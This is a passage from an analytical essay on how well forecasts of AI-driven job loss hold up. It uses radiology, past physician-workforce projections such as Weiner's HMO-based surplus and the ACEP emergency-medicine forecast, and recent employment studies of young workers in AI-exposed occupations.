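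The tools that seem to be spreading fastest help radiologists write reports. Radiology Partners, a large group of practices, had given such a tool to thousands of radiologists by June 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Introduces Mosaic Reporting*, 2026). In November, Rad AI projected that its reporting tools would reach 20 per cent of the American market, or more than 80 million exams a year (Imaging Technology News, *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market*, 2026).

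Evidence on time savings is mixed. Northwestern Engineering's *New AI Transforms Radiology with Speed, Accuracy Never Seen Before* (2025) describes a large clinical study in which a system that drafts reports raised radiologists' productivity by up to 40 per cent without reducing their accuracy. But Curtis Langlotz, director of Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that tools for detecting abnormalities and flagging urgent scans can slow radiologists down, because someone has to identify the false detections.

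Some companies now build whole practices around AI. Epsilon Health, for example, employs radiologists and builds AI into their work. AuntMinnie's *Epsilon Health raises $27.6M for AI-native radiology practice* reports the company's claims that it processes more than 2,500 studies a day and is on track to review 1 per cent of the country's daily X-rays in 2026. For forecasting jobs, it would be more useful to know how many studies each of its radiologists reads compared with radiologists elsewhere.

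### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Hinton has revised his forecast several times. In 2023 he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, according to The New Republic. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

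In a June 2026 interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he went further and called it a bad prediction. His first explanation was that "health care is elastic", so people have more scans as AI makes reading them cheaper. He also admitted that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to anyone. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but does not know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

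Hinton's first explanation is doubtful. AI could have increased demand in this way only by making scans cheaper or quicker to get. Instead, reports took longer and radiologists' pay rose. The waits might have been even longer without AI, but a fall in price seems unlikely to have produced most of the extra scans. They more likely came from an ageing population, wider insurance coverage and doctors' growing use of imaging, which is closer to Cooper's account than to Hinton's.

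There is better evidence that demand is elastic from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Mousa reports that radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose within a year by 27 per cent for ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans. Studies found that the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for emergency patients who were sent home. Doctors began ordering whole-body CT scans routinely for injured patients, rather than only in exceptional cases. Imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent from 2000 to 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

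Even this does not show that the elasticity was above 1. If productivity everywhere rose by 27 per cent, 60 per cent more imaging would require 26 per cent more radiologists. If it rose by 98 per cent, the country would need 19 per cent fewer. The true productivity gain was probably between the two, and some of the extra imaging would have happened even if hospitals had kept using film.

Another explanation is that radiologists also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach, as well as read images. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If AI made them 40 per cent faster at this part of the job, the best result from Northwestern, it would save them about 10 per cent of their working time. If scans grew by almost 5 per cent a year, the growth would use up that saving in a little over two years.

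The three hospitals may not be typical, however. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and spend nearly all their time on images. The same improvement would save them 29 per cent of their time, and absorbing that saving would take more than seven years of growth.

Legal and insurance rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. The FDA sets a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. It also requires new approval when a developer retrains a model, so approved products lag behind the best available AI. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, partly because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients.

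Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." In his view, regulation is the main obstacle. An AuntMinnie commentary counters that AI is not ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale.

There is good evidence that the tools have been weaker than their test results suggested. Most look for one kind of abnormality in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Mousa reports that a tool's performance can fall by up to 20 percentage points when researchers test it on data from other hospitals. Of the 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38 per cent were tested on data from only one hospital.

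An earlier technology, software for finding breast cancer, had similar problems. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare later paid radiologists $7 extra for each mammogram they read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using it for about 74 per cent of American mammograms. But researchers found that doctors at clinics that had adopted the software performed 20 per cent more biopsies and discovered no more cancers than before. Medicare stopped the extra payments in 2018.

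AI has improved since most of these studies. In September 2026 the journal *Science* published a general-purpose medical imaging model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). Imaging AI may therefore not be limited to single findings for much longer.

Hinton was largely right about accuracy on particular tasks. Knowable Magazine concludes that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists at some of them. But a hospital may still want both AI and radiologists. In an example from Langlotz, a tool finds 95 per cent of lung nodules and radiologists find 90 per cent, but the radiologists would still find some that the tool missed.

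Weak tools and legal barriers together best explain why radiologists still read most scans, and growing demand explains why hospitals want more radiologists. The first two causes would be easier to separate if some country let software sign reports on its own. Radiologists' other tasks have probably mattered less so far because AI has not taken over enough of the reading to make radiologists depend on them, but those tasks will matter more if it does.

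### Whether other jobs are like radiology

Gans treats radiologists as the canary in the coal mine. Radiology looked unusually easy to automate, so the fact that radiologists still have jobs should make people less worried about other jobs. If radiologists had lost their jobs, the evidence would have been less clear, because AI might not have been the cause.

*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* disputes this. Its author sampled ten AI radiology products and found that patients could not legally buy any of them for their own use. Only one had a billing code, and that product still required human labour. Providers could not charge extra for using the other nine. A hospital that replaced its radiologists would also risk being sued. Few other workers have this much protection, so radiologists keeping their jobs is weak evidence that others will keep theirs.

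The essay also argues that the number of radiologists is a poor measure of demand because the profession limits how many people can enter it. If demand fell, pay might fall while everyone kept working. This is a fair point about employment figures, but radiologists' pay rose. The legal barriers can explain why hospitals could not replace radiologists, but not, by themselves, why hospitals competed harder to hire them.

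The shortage of radiologists makes radiology unusual. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) summarises a vendor's finding that hospitals are buying AI to increase capacity rather than to replace radiologists. In May 2026, jobs that had been open for more than 60 days equalled nearly 4 per cent of the workforce, so AI could do that much of the work before any radiologist became superfluous. Occupations with more applicants than jobs have no such gap for AI to fill first.

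Radiology also depends on technologists, who position patients and operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of them than expected for a labour market of its size, according to O'Donnell and Jones (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. Faster reading will not lead to many more scans if there are too few technologists to perform them.

In other occupations demand may respond much less. Hinton thinks people will not make many more calls to dispute bills just because call centres can answer more cheaply, so he expects AI to put call-centre staff out of work. His interviewer objected that when AI takes the simple calls, employees spend longer on the difficult ones and can do more for each customer. Something similar happened to doctors who handed over routine cases, but companies must be willing to pay for the longer calls. Mousa gives content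 moderation as an example of work that software already dominates, where machines make 94 per cent of decisions on Facebook and 98 per cent on Instagram.

### Which AI forecasts include demand

Most of the forecasts of AI and jobs described earlier do not estimate how demand will respond.

| Forecast | Treatment of demand |
|---|---|
| Exposure scores | None |
| Gupta and Kumar's displacement risks for 2030 | None |
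| Amodei's warning of May 2025 | No stated estimate |
| Hinton's comments of June 2026 | Elastic in health care, much less so in call centres, with no figures |
| Scenarios by Korinek and colleagues | Customers buy more when tasks become cheaper, but not enough to offset the labour saved |
| BLS employment projections | Expected demand affects each occupation's projected growth |

Amodei later suggested that the last tenth of a job could grow to fill people's time. That also depends on demand, which he did not estimate. Employers will keep all their workers only if customers want roughly ten times as much of the work.

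Korinek and colleagues effectively set the elasticity below 1 in their main version, although published estimates are both above and below 1. In the earlier example, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1.5 turned a loss of 14 jobs in every 100 into a gain of 16, so this assumption alone can determine whether a forecast shows displacement.

In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32.4 per cent higher than it would be without AI. If the relationship Cooper described between GDP and demand for doctors still held, the country would eventually want about 23 per cent more doctors. But that relationship comes from a period when more medical care nearly always required more medical workers. Workers also received a larger share of national income then than they do in the scenario, and people who lose income may buy less care.

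A forecast that includes demand can still estimate it badly. ACR's researchers project that the number of scans Americans have will grow by 2055, with increases ranging from 17 per cent for MRI to 25 per cent for CT. They expect the number of radiologists to grow by 20.9 per cent if departures stay at their recent rate, so they conclude that the shortage will remain about the same. Yet caseloads rose by 31 per cent in the six years before 2024. If scans grew at half that rate, their number would roughly double by 2055.

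## Extrapolating from unusual organisations

Planners who used HMOs as a benchmark extrapolated from a few unusual organisations rather than from past trends, assuming that the rest of the country could work the same way. An early comparison by Steinwachs and Weiner suggested that at HMO staffing levels the country would need 20 per cent fewer primary care doctors for children in 1990 than GMENAC had projected, and 50 per cent fewer for adults. Jonathan Weiner later applied the method to the whole profession to get his projected surplus of 165,000 doctors.

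### Weiner's calculation

Weiner (1994) made his forecast while Congress was debating a national health reform built largely on managed care. He assumed that by 2000 every American would have insurance, and that 40 to 65 per cent would receive their care from integrated managed care networks. He then took the staffing of existing HMOs and adjusted it for four differences between them and the rest of the country, which Green and colleagues list:

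| Reason for the adjustment | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| HMO members differ in age and sex from other Americans | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| HMOs leave out the uninsured and people on Medicaid | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Members get some care outside the plan | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| Doctors employed by HMOs are less productive | 0.85 | 1.05 |

The net correction is only 5 per cent, because the productivity adjustment cancels most of the combined effect of the other three. If each doctor outside HMOs does more work, the country needs fewer doctors to provide the same care.

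The forecast therefore depends heavily on the productivity adjustment. The Institute of Medicine's *The Nation's Physician Workforce* (1996) gives an average of 138 doctors per 100,000 members in five large HMOs, against 180 per 100,000 people nationally. These figures, which are not Weiner's own, show the scale of the effect. All four adjustments together raise the HMO ratio from 138 to 145, still well below the national ratio. Without the productivity adjustment, it rises to about 170, and three-quarters of the apparent saving disappears.

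Weiner expected primary care to be roughly in balance and the supply of specialists to exceed the requirement by more than 60 per cent. Cooper later overstated this in AANS Neurosurgeon's *Adjusted Needs Modeling the Specialty Physician Workforce*, writing that Weiner had predicted a surplus of 65 per cent of all specialists. If there are 160 specialists for every 100 the country requires, the surplus is 60 out of 160, or 38 per cent of all specialists.

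### What the adjustments missed

Two people of the same age and sex can differ greatly in health. Fixed payments reward HMOs for attracting people who are healthier than average. Robinson (2004) points out in *The Limits of Prepaid Group Practice* that no formula fully corrects for this. If HMO members were healthier than Weiner's adjustments allowed for, the rest of the country would need more doctors than he calculated.

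HMOs also depended on doctors they did not employ. Cooper made this argument about Kaiser Permanente, a large HMO whose members mostly see doctors from its own medical groups. Kaiser had few Medicaid patients, was not set up to treat the uninsured, and sent members elsewhere for care they rarely needed. Weiner had allowed for all of this, but his allowances were small and he had to estimate them.

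Congress did not enact universal insurance, but that alone should have made the surplus larger, because leaving millions of people uninsured reduced the demand for doctors. In projections that start from 2000, HRSA estimated that uninsured people used 60 per cent as much family medicine, 22 per cent as much orthopaedic surgery and 18 per cent as much cardiology as people of the same age and sex who had traditional insurance. The failure of the reform did hurt Weiner's forecast, though, because the reform was supposed to move people into managed care networks.

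### Managed care without the savings

Managed care spread anyway, but mostly in a looser form. This table combines figures from the American Hospital Association's *TrendWatch Chartbook 2018* (2018) and KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), and covers Americans insured through an employer. A preferred provider organisation (PPO) lets members see almost any doctor but charges them less to see those on its list. A point-of-service plan is a cross between a PPO and an HMO.

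| Year | Traditional insurance | HMO | Point-of-service | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 73% | 16% | Not counted separately | 11% |
| 1996 | 27% | 31% | 14% | 28% |
| 1999 | 10% | 28% | 24% | 39% |
| 2006 | 3% | 20% | 13% | 60% |
| 2017 | Under 1% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| 2026 | Under 1% | 12% | 8% | 50% |

(From 2006 most of the remaining workers had high-deductible plans, which the survey counts separately.)

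In 1999 HMOs and point-of-service plans together covered 52 per cent of these workers, in the middle of Weiner's range. But few of the plans resembled the HMOs whose staffing he had used. According to Relias Media's *HMOs now cover nearly 30% of insured Americans*, 67 per cent of HMOs in 1996 were associations of independent doctors who accepted agreed rates. Only 19 per cent employed their own doctors or relied on a dedicated medical group, although some of those plans were very large.

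The looser plans saved little of doctors' time. HRSA estimated that, in the median specialty, members of HMOs with closed networks used 14 per cent less care than people with traditional insurance. In 13 of the 18 specialties, members of other managed care plans were within 10 per cent of people with traditional insurance. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the share of Americans in managed care and still been wrong about how many doctors they would use.

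Under the Institute of Medicine's ratios, the national requirement for doctors depends on the share of people in tightly run plans. If such plans need 145 doctors per 100,000 people and all other care needs 180, putting 65 per cent of the population in them reduces the requirement by 13 per cent. The reduction is 8 per cent if the share is 40 per cent, and 2 per cent if it is 10 per cent. The assumption about how far HMOs would spread mattered more than the net correction for who their members were.

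### Why tightly run HMOs did not spread

HMOs saved most on specialists, and many Americans objected to having less access to them. In KFF's *Kaiser/Harvard National Survey of Americans’ Views on Managed Care* (1997), 59 per cent of 1,204 adults said managed care had made it harder for sick people to see specialists, and 61 per cent said doctors now spent less time with patients. Yet 64 per cent of people in the most restrictive plans graded their own plan A or B. The backlash is therefore weak evidence that HMOs gave poor care, but it made them harder to sell. Cooper thought doctors had resented the limits on their fees and the public the limits on their care.

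Robinson gives a further reason. An HMO with its own doctors needs a large local membership to offer members enough choice and spread its costs. Kaiser had built that membership on the West Coast between the 1950s and the 1970s, when few independent medical groups competed with it. When it expanded elsewhere in the 1980s, it had competitors everywhere. Many people were also unwilling to choose a group of doctors while healthy and stay with it when they fell ill.

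Kaiser eventually gave up its expansion in North Carolina. *The Rise and Fall of a Kaiser Permanente Expansion Region* (Gitterman, Weiner and colleagues, 2003; Bryan Weiner, not Jonathan) used interviews and enrolment and financial data to find out why. It attributed the withdrawal to a combination of political, economic and organisational forces, and found no inherent flaw in Kaiser's way of working. That may vindicate Kaiser, but it does not help the forecast, because a way of working that succeeds only in certain places will not much change how many physicians the country needs.

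Some people saw the risk at the time. The Institute of Medicine's committee expected managed care to keep growing, but could not rule out that much of American medicine would keep paying doctors for each service. It thought managed care might not be viable in some regions or for some groups of patients, and that people might pay for care outside it themselves.

### Weiner's defence

Weiner returned to the subject in 2004 with a study of eight HMOs, described in *Kaiser cited as staffing model* (Croasdale, 2004). The HMOs had 160 doctors per 100,000 members, compared with 229 per 100,000 people nationally, and their ratios were 22 to 37 per cent below the national average. The differences were largest in certain specialties. Kaiser had 2.9 cardiologists per 100,000 members, against 6.6 nationally, and 5.7 psychiatrists, against 13.5, but it had 15.3 paediatricians, much closer to the national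 19.0.

He conceded that the backlash made Kaiser's model unlikely to spread. But he argued that the country should hesitate before assuming a shortage, and should judge any shortage by its effect on patients, not by unfilled jobs. David Goodman, a paediatrician and researcher at Dartmouth, agreed that good care with a third fewer doctors cast doubt on how much the number of doctors matters.

Critics questioned the comparison because Weiner had counted HMO doctors by hours worked, while the national lists counted anyone who worked at least 21 hours a week as one doctor. Weiner had tried to correct for this by cutting the national ratio by 18 per cent, from 280 to 229. That cut removed more than two-fifths of the original gap, so the size of the remaining gap depends greatly on whether 18 per cent was right. Kaiser also had 93 per cent of the members in the study, so the eight HMOs were close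 to a single example.

Salsberg and Forte (2004), in *Benefits and pitfalls in applying the experience of prepaid group practices*, credited Weiner with better methods than earlier comparisons had used, but still thought it wrong to base national physician numbers on such comparisons. HealthDay's *Predicted Doctor Shortage Not Inevitable* quotes Salsberg's warning that doing so "could lead to major shortages, access problems and public dissatisfaction".

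Weiner's defence is reasonable as a claim about what is possible. If Kaiser can look after 8 million people with so few doctors, a country could in principle organise its care the same way. But in his 1994 article he forecast the number of surplus doctors in a particular year, and that forecast depended on people joining such plans.

### AI forecasts from unusual firms and users

Some claims about AI and jobs also generalise from unusual organisations. Axios drew conclusions about mid-level coders in general from Mark Zuckerberg's expectations for AI at Meta. Meta develops its own AI, and its engineers write code, which computers can often test automatically. Insurers and hospitals lack both advantages for most of their work. The 40 per cent gain for radiologists at Northwestern comes from one clinical study, and other hospitals may have different scans, staff and software.

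Another example starts from a single call centre. Murugan and colleagues cite an experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which generative AI raised the number of issues staff resolved per hour by 15 per cent. They reason that a gain of this size, at scale, would disrupt countries such as India and the Philippines, where many people work in call centres. With that gain, 87 people could do the work of 100 if the number of calls stayed the same.

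But less experienced and less skilled staff gained more from the AI, so a call centre's average gain depends on its mix of staff. If new staff gain 25 per cent and experienced staff gain 5, a call centre with equal numbers of each gains 15 per cent, while one where a fifth of staff are new gains 9. Adjusting for the mix of staff is the same kind of correction as Weiner's for age and sex. If the second mix is typical and 40 per cent of call centres adopt the AI, the average gain across the industry is 3.6 per cent.

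Extrapolating from that experiment could also underestimate AI's effect. AI has improved greatly since then, so a call centre that adopted it today might gain much more than 15 per cent. HMO staffing was fairly stable, but a measurement of what AI can do may be out of date before anyone uses it in a forecast.

Forecasts based on one chatbot's users also have a sampling problem. Murugan and colleagues compared countries and found that a rise of 0.10 in average AI exposure was associated with 12 times as much use of Claude per working-age person. The same rise was associated with an increase of 19 percentage points in the share of people using any of the generative AI tools that Microsoft tracks. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures the amount of use and the second the share of people who use the tools, but Claude use is clearly concentrated in the countries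 with the most office work. Women were more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries, yet other research they cite finds women less likely to adopt AI at work. Data on current users may therefore be a poor guide to people who have not started using AI.

### The gap between potential and observed use

Anthropic's figures for computer and mathematical occupations show most clearly how far AI use lags behind its potential. Observed exposure is 33 per cent, while potential exposure is 94 per cent. A forecaster who treats potential as actual use starts with nearly three times as much AI work as one who uses observed exposure.

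Part of that gap comes from the scoring rather than from people failing to use AI. Assisting a person earns half credit, so observed exposure would be only 47 per cent even if people in these occupations used Claude to assist with every feasible task. But the gap may also be understated, because the 2023 ratings of feasible tasks are out of date.

Showing how fast the gap between potential and use is closing would take repeated measurements by the same method. Even then, the gap could widen while use grew quickly, and the growth in use matters more for a forecast of jobs. If potential rose from 60 to 90 per cent of an occupation's work while use rose from 20 to 35 per cent, use would have grown by three-quarters, but the gap would have widened from 40 points to 55.

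Forecasters have relied on assumptions about how fast AI will be adopted. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI use is 40 per cent of its potential at the start of 2030. On Anthropic's measure, computer occupations had already reached 35 per cent of their potential by early 2026. The two percentages measure different things, but roughly speaking, the whole workforce in the 2030 scenario uses AI about as much as computer workers did in 2026. Gupta and Kumar assume far faster adoption in the San Francisco Bay Area.

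Counting the firms that use AI would not show how many of them need fewer people as a result. A firm counts as an adopter even if its staff only occasionally ask a chatbot for help, just as a loose association of independent doctors counted as an HMO whether or not it needed fewer doctors.

### When early adopters are a good guide

Early adopters are a good guide when other organisations have the same reasons to adopt the change and the same conditions that made it work. Kaiser's experience in California would have been a good guide to Oregon, where it also gained a large membership and succeeded, but a poor one to Dallas and Kansas City, where it could not reach the same scale and failed. Robinson adds that scale was necessary but not sufficient, since many other HMOs that grew large early on failed later.

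By this standard, one software company's results should be a fairly good guide to other software companies with similar code and similarly skilled engineers. They are a much weaker guide to radiology, where the law requires a doctor's signature and one mistake can kill a patient. Forecasters can test the assumption by comparing the first firms to adopt AI in an industry with those that follow. If the later firms save as much labour as the first ones did, the case for applying the early results to the rest of the industry is stronger.

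## Starting-year errors and what employment data can show

A surplus is a small difference between two large numbers, so a staffing ratio like Weiner's can be nearly right and still give a badly wrong surplus. GMENAC's forecast for 2000 is a simple example:

*643,000 doctors supplied − 498,000 required = a surplus of 145,000*

If the country needed 10 per cent more doctors, the requirement would rise to 547,800 and the surplus would fall by about a third, to 95,200. The original requirement for 2000 was 3.4 times the original surplus, so each 1 per cent error in the requirement changes the surplus by 3.4 per cent.

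The multiplier grows as the gap between supply and requirement shrinks. GMENAC projected a surplus of 70,000 physicians for 1990 on a requirement of 466,000, which gives a multiplier of 6.7. Ahern and colleagues report that the federal bureau estimated the 1990 requirement at 570,200. With that requirement, GMENAC's supply figure would have implied a shortage of 34,200, although the comparison is rough because the two bodies counted residents differently. In Australia's projection for 2048, an error of less than 1 per cent in the requirement would erase the shortage.

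Small errors in a supply forecast can also cause large errors in the projected surplus. Most supply forecasts that researchers checked against later counts were within 10 per cent, which is good for a head count. But 10 per cent of 643,000 doctors is 64,300, or 44 per cent of GMENAC's projected surplus.

Forecasts of displacement have the same weakness, because they depend on the difference between growth in demand and growth in output per worker. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people, output per worker rises by 30 per cent and demand rises by 25 per cent. Employers then need 96 people. If demand turns out 10 per cent higher than forecast, they need 106.

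### A forecast surplus of emergency doctors

Planners also have to decide how large the gap between supply and requirement was in the base year, and they usually assume there was none. If there was already a shortage, they end up treating it as normal in the forecast.

A task force convened by the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) made this assumption when it forecast a surplus of 7,845 emergency doctors by 2030. Marco, Courtney and colleagues (2021), in *The Emergency Medicine Physician Workforce*, started from 143.5 million emergency visits in 2018. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants handled 15 per cent of visits alone, which left about 2,342 a year for each doctor. The task force took that as the right workload. For 2030 it expected 159.47 million visits, with the other clinicians handling 20 per cent, and emergency specialists handling 94 per cent of the visits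 left to doctors:

*159.47 million × 0.80 ÷ 2,342 × 0.94 = 51,205 emergency specialists*

Suppose emergency departments in 2018 needed 5 per cent more doctors than they had. The requirement for 2030 would also be 5 per cent higher, and the surplus would fall to about 5,300, a third less than the forecast. Marco and colleagues argued that the market had come close enough to balance. But they also said that the specialty had historically had too few doctors and had been trying to catch up with the country's needs, which makes a balance in 2018 less plausible.

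On the supply side, the task force started with 47,260 emergency specialists. It assumed that 3 per cent would leave each year and that the number finishing residency would grow by 2 per cent a year from 2023. In the table below, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption changed | Supply in 2030 | Required | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59,050 | 51,205 | 7,845 |
| Attrition of 2% | 64,979 | 51,205 | 13,774 |
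| Attrition of 4% | 53,691 | 51,205 | 2,486 |
| Other clinicians still handle 15% of visits | 59,050 | 54,405 | 4,645 |
| No growth in residency graduates after 2023 | 57,990 | 51,205 | 6,785 |

The assumed attrition rate affects the results most. Raising it from 3 to 4 per cent lowers supply by 9 per cent and removes two-thirds of the surplus. Changing several assumptions at once gave results ranging from a shortage of 2,855 physicians to a surplus of 14,937. After the report appeared, graduating residents feared there would be no jobs, but Gettel, Courtney and Venkatesh (2022) noted in *Emergency Medicine Workforce Entry & Attrition* that the result for 4 per cent attrition had drawn less attention.

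Attrition was already above 3 per cent before the pandemic. *The 2013 to 2019 Emergency Medicine Workforce*, by Gettel, Courtney and colleagues, used Medicare payment records to count the emergency doctors who stopped working in the field. Each year 3.8 to 4.9 per cent left permanently and another 0.8 to 1.6 per cent left temporarily, for a total above 5 per cent. Mark Courtney also co-wrote the original forecast.

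The total of more than 5 per cent somewhat overstates the forecast's error, because the task force had modelled net attrition. Between 0.8 and 1.4 per cent of doctors came back each year, roughly offsetting the temporary departures. It is therefore fairer to compare the task force's 3 per cent with the 3.8 to 4.9 per cent who left for good. An attrition rate of 3.8 per cent still leaves a modest surplus, while 4.9 per cent produces a shortage of about 2,000 doctors if the pattern in the table continues.

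Attrition rates also change over time. Physician's Weekly describes a later study in which the annual rate for emergency doctors varied between 3.1 and 6.6 per cent from 2013 to 2021. *Trends in Physician Exit From Fee-for-Service Medicare* reports that, among all doctors who billed Medicare, the share who stopped each year doubled from 1.8 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2023. A planner who measured attrition correctly in the base year could still have the wrong rate ten years later.

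The task force based its demand forecast on visits from 2017 and 2018. *Post-Pandemic Evaluation of Emergency Medicine Workforce Stability* (Chaudhary and Agrawal, 2026) also criticizes the task force, mistakenly, for using figures from 2020, when patients stayed away from hospitals. The pandemic did affect the forecast's accuracy, however. In 2022 monthly visits were still below their 2019 level, which on its own would make the surplus larger. But the share of visits that involved critical care had risen from 7.9 to 11.0 per cent, and admitted patients stayed longer in the emergency department. Counting visits captures the fall in their number but misses the extra work in each one, as it did for doctors in the 1990s.

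Nobody can yet say whether the surplus will appear. Edward Salsberg, the workforce researcher who had warned against applying HMO staffing to the whole country, led the consultants behind the forecast. In 2023 he found that attrition was still unusually high, but he expected an eventual surplus because residency programmes kept growing, according to ACEP (2023). The forecast may have changed the supply of emergency physicians, since applications for emergency residencies fell sharply in 2022 and again in 2023, according to *Five-Year Trends in Emergency Medicine Match Results and Future Outlook*. Applications had recovered by 2025, according to Chaudhary and Agrawal.

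### Why 2022 is a difficult base year

Most studies of AI and employment start around November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers typically compare occupations more exposed to AI with those less exposed, and treat any later divergence in employment as a possible effect of AI. This method works only if employment in the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI.

There are good reasons to doubt that they would have. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. A change in American tax law that year stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development immediately. All of this could have reduced hiring in office and computing jobs even without chatbots.

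An earlier starting year can be worse. Suppose that exposed and less exposed occupations each employed 100 young people before the pandemic. In 2020 employment fell to 95 in the exposed occupations, where staff could work from home, and to 80 in the others. By 2023 both were back at 100. A researcher who started in 2020 would find that employment grew by about 5 per cent in exposed occupations and 25 per cent in the others, and might blame AI for the difference. For this reason, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) warns against attributing differences measured from such a base period to AI.

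The actual figures show a similar swing. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth. By mid-2020, relative employment in the exposed occupations had risen about 13 percentage points above its 2018–19 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points, of which roughly 13 only reversed the pandemic gain. It was back near its 2018–19 level by November 2022, which makes that month a fairly normal starting point on this measure. If the decline were only a reversal of the pandemic boom, it should also have ended then, but it continued for more than three years.

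Interest rates, the explanation suggested by Frank and colleagues' unemployment records, are harder to rule out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate barely changed when they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. But they based that sensitivity on rate changes before 2020, and it mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

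### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI is affecting employment still concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses data from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups using the 2023 exposure scores.

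From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

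The 19 per cent shortfall arose because firms hired fewer of these young people, not because more of them lost their jobs. They became less likely to leave or lose a job after 2022. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, while employment held steady or grew where they use it mainly for assistance. Displacement by AI should produce this pattern, and interest rates alone do not obviously explain it.

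Other results weaken the case. The estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups halves from 18 percentage points to 9 after an adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation. One reason to adjust is that schooling disrupted by the pandemic may have harmed young graduates' prospects independently of AI. But education may also be part of how AI affects jobs, since AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. In that case the adjustment removes some of the real effect. The data cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

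The gap is also much smaller in government data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions in the survey's weights, in their summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average American firm, so the national effect may well be smaller than 19 per cent.

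Studies with other data also find weaker demand for young workers, and Meng and Chen (2026) summarise several in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* Tucker (2026) used government records on employers and found a relative decline of 12.4 per cent for 22- to 24-year-olds by mid-2025, attributing up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. In France, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI*, permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

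Some evidence suggests causes other than AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI, where it should have been largest if AI were the cause. Meng and Chen report that young Americans in exposed jobs suffered similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. AI probably accounts for some of the recent decline, given how long the decline has lasted and which jobs it has affected, but the share is unknown.

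Hinton expected AI to put call centre staff out of work. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, charts ADP employment of customer service representatives from 2021 to 2026. Employment of the youngest fell after ChatGPT's release, while employment of older representatives stayed fairly stable or grew. So far this looks like reduced hiring rather than the general loss of jobs that Hinton predicted. But the ADP panel follows firms that stayed in business, so it would miss a contractor that closed because its clients had switched to AI. It also covers only American payrolls, so it leaves out call centres in India and the Philippines.

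### Studies that found no overall effect

Studies of the whole workforce have mostly found no clear effect. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) compared changes in employment and unemployment with several measures of AI exposure and use, and found no sign of a relationship. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the faster change had begun before AI was widely used. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, the lab's early 2026 report reached a similar conclusion and suggested that some companies might be blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

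Johnston and Makridis (2026) used American data up to 2024 and found that employment grew more in sectors with greater exposure to AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026).

In the most recent test, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared new graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with previous summers, and with unemployment among older graduates and young people without degrees. They reasoned that any effect should be easiest to see in summer, when many graduates are looking for work, and that 2026 might be the first year of wide enough AI use. They found no significant rise in new graduates' unemployment. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but that measure did not rise significantly either.

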